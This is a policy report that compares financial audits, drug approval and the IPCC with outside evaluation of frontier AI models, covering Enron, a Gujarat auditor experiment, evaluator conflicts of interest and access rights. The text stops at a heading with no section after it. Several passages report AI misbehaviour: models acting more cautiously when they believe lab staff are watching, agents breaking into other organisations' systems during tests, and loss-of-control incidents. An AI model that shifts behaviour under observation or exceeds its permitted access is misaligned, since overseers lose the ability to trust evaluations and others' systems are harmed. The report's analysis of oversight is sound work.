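# Lessons from financial auditing, clinical trials and the IPCC for credible AI testing

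## Three trusted institutions and how AI is tested now

Independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside an AI company examine its models, and sometimes the company itself, and report what they find. Most attention goes to frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies already test their own models and publish results. A typical claim is that a new model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or that its safeguards will block such help. The company earns money if people believe the claim, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is in unreleased versions of the model, training records and internal logs.

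Publishing more would only partly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The public record also rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes outside audits, told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

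Investors, patients and governments have faced versions of this problem for much longer. The financial audit, the drug regulator and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are three institutions that developed to deal with it. All three are well trusted, though each has failed publicly.

In a financial audit, a company prepares its annual financial statements and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, gives an opinion on them. The auditor works out where errors or fraud are most likely, tests the company's internal controls, checks a sample of transactions against invoices and contracts, and asks banks and customers to confirm balances. It then states whether the statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects" under the accounting rules, where "material" means big enough to matter to an investor's decision. The opinion provides reasonable assurance,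 which means high but not absolute confidence, and does not address whether the company is a good investment. US law requires listed companies to publish audited statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, inspects and disciplines their auditors.

The sponsor of a new drug, usually a pharmaceutical company, designs the trials, pays for them, and runs them or hires a contractor to do so. Small studies test for obvious harm, further studies test for a workable dose, and large trials then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, assigning patients at random. In the United States, the sponsor sends the results, including individual patient records, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's own physicians and statisticians rework the analysis, and its inspectors can visit the trial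 sites. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, so missing evidence counts against the sponsor.

The IPCC deals with claims that are mostly public already but too numerous for any one reader to weigh. Two United Nations bodies set it up in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It runs no experiments. Hundreds of scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, read the published research and write an assessment of what it supports and how firmly. They use a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present.

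### Three different jobs

An auditor checks whether the accounts a company has prepared are true, so an audit can be faultless even if the business is hopeless. A drug regulator licenses products, and must also judge whether a drug's benefits justify its harms. The IPCC summarises climate science without certifying or forbidding anything, and governments decide how to use its assessments.

People now want AI testers to do all three jobs. Brundage and colleagues mainly have verifying in mind. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a licensing role in an essay that The Decoder described in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted mandatory testing by qualified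 third parties for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers), and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. The United States had only a voluntary review before release, set up by an order of 2 June 2026, as PPC Land reported in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The International AI Safety Report does the summarising job, using some of the IPCC's methods.

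A test done for one purpose can mislead readers who use it for another. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 and concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR said its summary did not cover the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour follows the goals and limits its makers intended. The assessment is a good answer to a narrow question, but anyone who read it as a licence, or as the state of the science on dangerous AI, would be badly misled.

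### Who tests frontier models

In this report, an evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or examines a developer's safety practices. Much of this work is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The value of these tests depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

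The best-known evaluators are small and specialised. METR measures how well models complete long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against the people who control them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, develops methods for examining how models behave, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biological risk. Commercial firms are also entering the field. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test models and their safeguards for Anthropic, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

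The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, test models by agreement with the developers. Neither can keep a model off the market, whereas a drug regulator can block a drug.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and, writing in January 2026, placed the best existing practice at the first level. At the fourth, an examiner could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The scale measures how far an examiner depends on the company's word, but AI testing has a further difficulty that accounting does not. Unlike a ledger, a model may change its answers depending on who it believes is examining it. Transluce kept a set of tasks constant and changed only who the model believed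 it was talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed it was talking to an employee of an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that clue has disappeared in newer ones.

### The pledges, the Accord and the letter

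By September 2026 the developers had their own reasons to want outside scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems in similar circumstances. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The first step he proposed was to have staff of outside organisations work inside developers as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and examine training as well as finished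 models.

Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", as Prothom Alo reported in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic followed through first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. Both schemes depend on the companies' goodwill, and Anthropic conceded in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

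The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, widened the circle. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

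- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord's oversight arrangement is close to the one for a listed company's financial accounts. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with rules the company did not write, whereas the Accord's outside assessor checks whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company itself, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they named no common auditor and no testing method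 (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Nor can anyone enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves room for turning the measures into law, and by November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation that would include embedded evaluators.

Between the pledges and the Accord came an attempt by the evaluators to set terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published an open letter on 18 September, and more than 100 people signed it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

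1. Companies should rely on evaluators that they neither own nor govern and that have no other significant business with them. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and should let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
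3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and allow publication after a time-limited round of redactions that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate, in court or otherwise, against evaluators that reach unflattering conclusions by reasonable methods, and funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
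5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private and candid conversations with staff, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories call these minimum conditions and point to AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for third-party evaluations, as one way to codify them. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already begun to use AEF-1. Staff of all three signed the letter, so it is partly a statement by suppliers about the terms they would like to work under. Auditors and drug reviewers also have strong views about access, so this is no reason to dismiss the letter.

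### Two audiences

The public is divided over AI risk, and people who think it is overstated tend to distrust alarming test results. They have some reason to. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that a model is frighteningly capable is also advertising for it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between the companies' warnings and their fundraising. Evaluators attract similar suspicion because many of their staff chose the work out of worry about the risks. An alarming result may also come from a contrived test, in which the evaluators pushed the model into behavior that no ordinary user would see.

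People who think AI risk is understated tend to distrust reassuring results. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so a clean report against those standards would hardly comfort him. David Duvenaud, who once led an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that OpenAI had not disclosed all its loss-of-control incidents. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who spoke to Krywko, expects embedded evaluators to adopt the company's outlook and calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Even if everyone acts in good faith, a result could be falsely reassuring because testers failed to draw out what the model can do or because the model behaved better under observation.

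The list of signatories to the Forum's letter suggests that the two camps can agree on procedure. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology, signed it, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasts in which AI escapes human control. It is easier, though, to agree on rules in advance than to accept an unwelcome result later. Most of the five conditions protect the evaluator from the company, which mainly addresses the concerns of people who expect a cover-up. The second condition, on differing viewpoints, and the promise of open methods address the concerns of people who suspect the evaluators of alarmism. None of the conditions requires an evaluator to say before a test what would count as a dangerous result.

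Drug regulators and the IPCC have more experience of facing critics on both sides, and some of their features exist for that reason. The table lists the features that people most often credit the three institutions for. A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before someone moves between the examiner and the organisation it examines. Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's questions, methods and primary outcome (the one measure used to judge the study) before the results are known. Where national rules differ, the entries describe the United States unless otherwise noted.

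| Feature | Financial audit | Drug approval | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Verifies a company's accounts | Licenses a product | Summarises published research |
| Who chooses the examiner | The company's audit committee | The law: one national regulator | Governments and observer bodies nominate authors; the IPCC's elected Bureau selects them |
| Who pays | The company under audit | The sponsor pays for the trials and pays fees towards the review | Governments, through voluntary contributions; authors work unpaid by the IPCC |
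| Access to private evidence | Yes: books, records and staff; without them, no clean opinion | Yes: patient-level data and site inspections; without them, no approval | No: authors rely on published work |
| Control over publication | The auditor words its own opinion; its working papers stay private | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, minus trade secrets | Authors control the full report; governments must agree the summary |
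| Rotation and cooling-off | Lead partner changes after five years; one-year wait before some jobs at the client; EU rules also make listed companies change firms | No rotation of reviewers; ethics rules limit what departing officials may do | New author team for each report, though many authors return |
| Liability and inspection | Investors can sue; the PCAOB inspects | The sponsor can face lawsuits over harm; the FDA inspects trials | No legal liability; review editors check that authors deal with comments |
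| Pre-registration | No, but accounting and auditing standards exist in advance | Yes, for most later-stage trials, with a primary outcome | No, but governments approve the outline in advance |
| Balanced authorship | No | No, though outside advisers sometimes meet in public | Yes: a mix of regions, disciplines and scientific views |

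## Who chooses and pays the tester

A company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Food producers, factories and carbon-offset projects often hire their own inspectors too. The weakness of this "auditee-pays" arrangement is that an examiner who upsets a client may lose its business. Enron's collapse in 2001 made it much harder to believe defenders' argument that a large accounting firm with thousands of clients wouldn't risk its reputation by giving a false opinion for one of them.

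### Enron and its auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the Houston energy company Enron from its creation in 1985. In the mid-1990s Andersen also took over much of Enron's internal audit, the department that checks a company's controls from inside. For the year 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Enron's accounts were wrong mainly because it kept certain companies and partnerships off its balance sheet. The rules at the time allowed this if an outside investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out a pension fund's share of a joint investment partnership without bringing the partnership's debts onto its own books. Its finance staff set up a company called Chewco, run by Enron employee Michael Kopper, to buy the share. Part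 of Chewco's supposed outside equity depended on cash from the partnership itself. Chewco therefore failed the 3% test, and Enron should have included both Chewco and the partnership in its own accounts from the start.

Other Enron entities dealt with partnerships run by Andrew Fastow, the company's chief financial officer, who was thus on both sides of the deals. Enron set up four of these entities, the Raptors, in 2000 to cover any fall in the value of certain Enron investments. The Raptors could pay mostly in Enron's own shares, so the protection would weaken if Enron's share price fell along with the investments. The Powers report, from an inquiry that William Powers chaired for Enron's board, concluded in February 2002 that these deals had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of the reported results. It also found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fee, for advice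 on Chewco and the Fastow partnerships. Andersen then approved the accounts that depended on them.

Enron's directors had their own reasons to blame Andersen, the company's auditor, but Andersen's files, obtained by congressional committees, support much of their criticism. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge, told the board's audit committee that some of Enron's accounting was high risk. In a handwritten note, he wrote that many of the practices "push limits". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that no director asked for a second opinion. Two years after Duncan's warning, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email about the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million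 a year, and decided to stay.

Carl Bass belonged to the Andersen group that advised partners on hard accounting questions, and from late 1999 he disputed how Enron booked some of its deals. Unlike most large firms, Andersen let the partners on an account override that group. Enron's accounting staff complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. In emails that a House committee published in 2002, he protested that Enron seemed to know what Andersen's partners said to one another in private.

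In October 2001 Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, mostly to correct an accounting error over the Raptors. On 8 November it restated its accounts back to 1997, which removed nearly $600 million of profit, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors charged its auditor, Andersen, over the destruction of Enron documents, and that firm collapsed too. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had misjudged one of the smaller entities but that Enron had withheld the key facts about Chewco. If he was right, an auditor paid by someone other than Enron might also have missed the problem with Chewco.

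### Did the consulting fees do it?

Many people concluded that the $27 million had bought Andersen's silence. Researchers could test whether such payments had this effect more generally, because from 2001 US companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for audit and non-audit work.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined the disclosures of about 3,000 companies. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit work were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and they made larger accounting adjustments that their business did not explain. Both are indirect signs that managers are manipulating reported profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the link with the adjustments largely vanished once they controlled for each company's performance.

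DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested auditor independence more directly in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* Auditors must warn publicly when they doubt that a client will survive the coming year, and clients strongly dislike these warnings. Among more than 1,100 financially distressed companies, those that paid their auditor more for non-audit services were no less likely to receive one. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000. They found no significant link between these restatements and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit, but some link with fees for unspecified services. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the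 business through the tax work.

The evidence that consulting fees in general make audits worse is weak. But these studies only compare large fees with small ones, and every company in them chose and paid its own auditor, so they cannot show that this arrangement is harmless.

The Enron account was worth protecting even without the consulting. It brought in $52 million, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which is why the argument that Andersen would protect its reputation seemed so strong. But the careers of the Houston partners depended on the account, and they had the power to override Bass.

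### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress acted on the theory that consulting work compromises an auditor's independence. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed company from keeping its books, designing its financial systems, running its internal audit, valuing its assets or performing management tasks for it, among other services. Under section 202, the board's audit committee must approve in advance any other work the auditor does, including tax advice. Kinney and colleagues later found little support for the bans on systems design and internal audit, although a ban may still reassure investors.

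Section 301 is more relevant to what happened to Bass. Independent directors on the audit committee now appoint the auditor, set its pay and supervise it, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer control the contract. These directors may not take consulting fees from the company, as John Wakeham did while on Enron's audit committee. But the company still pays the auditor, and the directors answer to shareholders, who dislike bad news. Enron's audit committee was warned in 1999 and did not act.

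### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when the client neither chooses nor pays the auditor. In every market they knew of, the examined party hired its examiner directly.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors, whom the plants hired and paid, visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. They had to be recertified every two years, could be decertified for false reports, and could serve the same plant for no more than three years running. Despite these safeguards, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000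 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the samples. The regulator believed the reports were useless and barely read them.

All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment, which ran through 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
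- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants repeated a random fifth of the readings. The visits, called back-checks, came without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

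Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The differences were large, particularly for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases. Auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract less notice than much lower ones. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

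| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: reported compliance in excess of true compliance | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

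The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants in the reformed group, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this. It seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a modest breach, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases in which a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore probably gave the dirtiest plants the strongest reason to cut pollution.

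The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks would let auditors pocket more money, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if back-checks were introduced without random assignment. The test lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300, are tentative.

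The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study, and plants in the reformed group did not pay for their audits. The experiment therefore did not test how plants would respond to a bill for an auditor they had not chosen, which matters particularly to anyone who wants to copy the scheme.

### Fees to the drug regulator

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a new drug. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee is about $4.7 million if the application includes clinical data. Companies also pay a yearly fee for approved products. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on its human drugs programme.

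Paying the FDA's review fee is very different from hiring one's own examiner. A company that dislikes its reviewers cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. It also owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency does not lose a client by rejecting an application.

Critics worry that the fees influence the FDA as a whole. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. The agency aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting an application. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later, including withdrawals from the market. FDA staff disputed the data in a published reply. Supporters of the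 fees say that slow reviews also cause deaths, and that reviews often took two years or more before the fees began in 1992. Even if the critics are right, the fees have bought faster reviews for the industry in general, which is a milder fault than buying a favourable verdict for the company that paid.

Before the FDA reviews a drug, the sponsor chooses and pays the people who run its trials, much as a company chooses and pays its auditor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review (Lundh et al., 2017), found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The FDA does its own analysis of the data to catch the effects of this bias.

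### Who pays for AI tests

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic gave the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture may work for other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

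Anthropic and Accenture have plenty of other business together. Tom's Guide noted that they already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic has described plans for a jointly funded "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture to design products around Claude models. Accenture advertises its Claude experts to corporate clients, along with Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform the two companies launched together.

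Andersen earned extra income by selling services to Enron. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so a damning report could hurt its own sales even if Anthropic never complained. US auditor-independence rules forbid an accounting firm from having this kind of direct business relationship with a company it audits. Anthropic is a small part of Accenture's revenue, but Enron was also a small part of Andersen's. The research on non-audit fees is a reason not to assume that Faculty's work will be bad, but it comes from a profession with settled standards, which embedded evaluation still lacks.

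METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment for evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. NDTV reported that METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens are worth money, and a developer can stop supplying them. METR has still been willing to criticize these developers publicly. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report on risks "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI research.

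That finding is good evidence against a cover-up, but it will do less to reassure a reader who suspects METR of alarmism. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Joe Bak-Coleman, an academic researcher, thinks this reply overlooks how the companies, funders and evaluators are connected. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among all of them. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on an oil investor's foundation. He expects to hear that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs,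 but he does not think this settles whether the public can trust the arrangement. Under METR's own conflict policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole group.

Donors have less influence over evaluators than clients do, because a donor does not usually need a particular report to be favorable. But a few donors support many evaluators. If those donors share an outlook, several evaluators may lean the same way, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

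Government evaluators don't depend on clients or donors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is funded by taxpayers and sets its own priorities, which include the use of AI in chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI systems that act on their own. But ministers want AI companies to invest in their countries, and in the United States the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. A state-funded evaluator also has some reason to stay on good terms with a developer if it needs the developer's permission to test.

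### AEF-1's rules on conflicts

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, handles ties between evaluators and developers mainly by limiting control and requiring disclosure. Its conditions include that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest, with the help of a checklist. The standard covers equity stakes and whether anyone on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

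People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to this document. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes it as full of holes. He complains that it is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the medical journal editors' policy, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest.

Some of the gaps look easy to fix. The control rule covers the developer being tested but does not expressly bar control by a rival, which might benefit from a harsh verdict. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and which was one of the evaluators OpenAI named in November. He acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar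 Goodfire from doing the evaluation. The panels that write American heart-disease guidelines have a stricter rule. A member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

Family ties are another gap. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses the company. He says nothing specific in the checklist would catch this. He also objects that the standard doesn't cover recent and prospective jobs and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A longer checklist would fix most of these problems.

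It would not deal with his remaining objection, that a developer can influence an evaluation through the prospect of future access. Every evaluator that needs an invitation has this conflict, even if it holds no shares, takes no fees and discloses everything. Enron had the same influence over Andersen, and also paid it. In its letter, the Forum asks developers not to retaliate against critical evaluators, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. Gujarat's auditors also worked under sensible written rules, but they became honest only when someone else chose their next assignment.

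### A levy for AI

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient examiner, and say that alternatives to payment by the examined company urgently need exploring. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Pooling the money would separate payment from any one report. But if each developer still decided which evaluators to admit, evaluators would have to stay on good terms with developers.

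A scheme closer to Gujarat's would need a law. Developers above a certain size would pay a yearly fee, regardless of what the evaluators found. A public body would hold the money, approve the evaluators, exclude any with a stake in the developer or its rivals, and choose one at random for each area of risk. It would pay the full cost of the work, including computing. A second team that could not compete for the same assignments would repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests. If five developers each contributed $200 million a year, the annual average of Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years, they would raise $1 billion a year.

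The first difficulty with assigning evaluators at random is that there are few of them. In the first year Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants, and all the firms were trained to take the same measurements. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialities, and a biosecurity laboratory would be a poor choice to investigate whether a model deceives its developers. Once evaluators with conflicts of interest were excluded, some assignments would have only one candidate. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an examiner needs time to learn the client's business. This would suit AI but would also slow the growth of the pool of evaluators.

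Back-checks would be harder too. Two laboratories that measure the same waste water should get about the same number, but two teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at elicitation. A back-check could still show that the first result was too low, if the second team gets the model to complete a dangerous task that the first team reported as beyond it. Overstatement is harder to score, because a repeat test can confirm an alarming result without showing that the test resembles anything a real user would do. A bonus for agreement might also lead evaluators to copy one another's methods and so share the same blind spots.

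It also matters what a bad report would lead to. Gujarat had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, yet about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the worst polluters seem to have been especially likely not to file. AI has no agreed limit that would define a false report of compliance, and the White House Accord gives nobody the power to collect a levy or to punish a developer that refuses an assigned evaluator. A voluntary scheme would probably attract the developers with the least to hide.

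If Congress solved all this, people who think developers bury bad results would have good reason to trust the reports more, because the Gujarat reform corrected a similar fault. The auditors there had skewed their readings to please the plants, and they largely stopped when they no longer gained by it. People who think evaluators exaggerate mostly blame the evaluators' convictions, which would not change if someone else paid them. If all the evaluators in a lottery share a view, the lottery will always pick someone who holds it. To win over the second group, the public body would have to approve some competent evaluators who doubt the dangers, and the hardest political fight would probably be over who judges their competence.

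## Mandated access to books, data and models

An evaluator chosen and paid by a public body would still need to see the evidence. Financial auditors and drug regulators have a legal right to inspect a company's private records, and the company cannot get the audit opinion or marketing approval it needs until they have done so.

### The right to look

Section 499 of the UK Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor a right of access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require information and explanations from directors and employees, from anyone else who holds the books, and from UK subsidiaries. Any of them who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on a material point commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If the auditor does not get the information it needs, it must say so in its published report.

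The FDA's rights start earlier in a product's life, since a sponsor may not test a new drug on people until it has filed a plan with the agency, which can put the trial on hold. The application for approval must include full case records for patients who died or who dropped out because of side effects. Inspectors compare the submission with the original charts at the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial, but in 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over six years. Still, a sponsor cannot be sure which sites the agency will pick, so even rare visits give it a reason to keep honest records.

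### What a refusal costs

An auditor denied access to records can withhold its opinion, which is quicker than suing for each missing document. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor says it lacked the evidence to form an opinion. A company that files late can lose its stock-exchange listing, and its lenders may be able to demand early repayment.

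In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, saying it could no longer rely on what the managers told it. The shares lost about a third of their value that day, and the company did not file its accounts until February 2025, with a new auditor. A committee set up by its board found no evidence of fraud. Auditors rarely resign in this way, partly because doing so can badly damage a company that turns out to be honest.

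The PCAOB's legal right to inspect auditors in China was not enough to get its inspectors in until Congress attached a penalty to refusal. The PCAOB has the power to inspect the auditors of US-listed companies wherever the firm is based, but the Chinese authorities kept its inspectors out for more than a decade. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to stop trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB had been unable to inspect for three consecutive years. Chinese officials signed an agreement in August 2022, and by that December the PCAOB reported full access.

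A drug company that refuses to show the FDA its data cannot sell the drug in the United States, and the FDA loses nothing. By contrast, an AI developer that turns away an evaluator such as METR can still release its model on schedule, and the evaluator has nothing to report.

### Wirecard and Aduhelm

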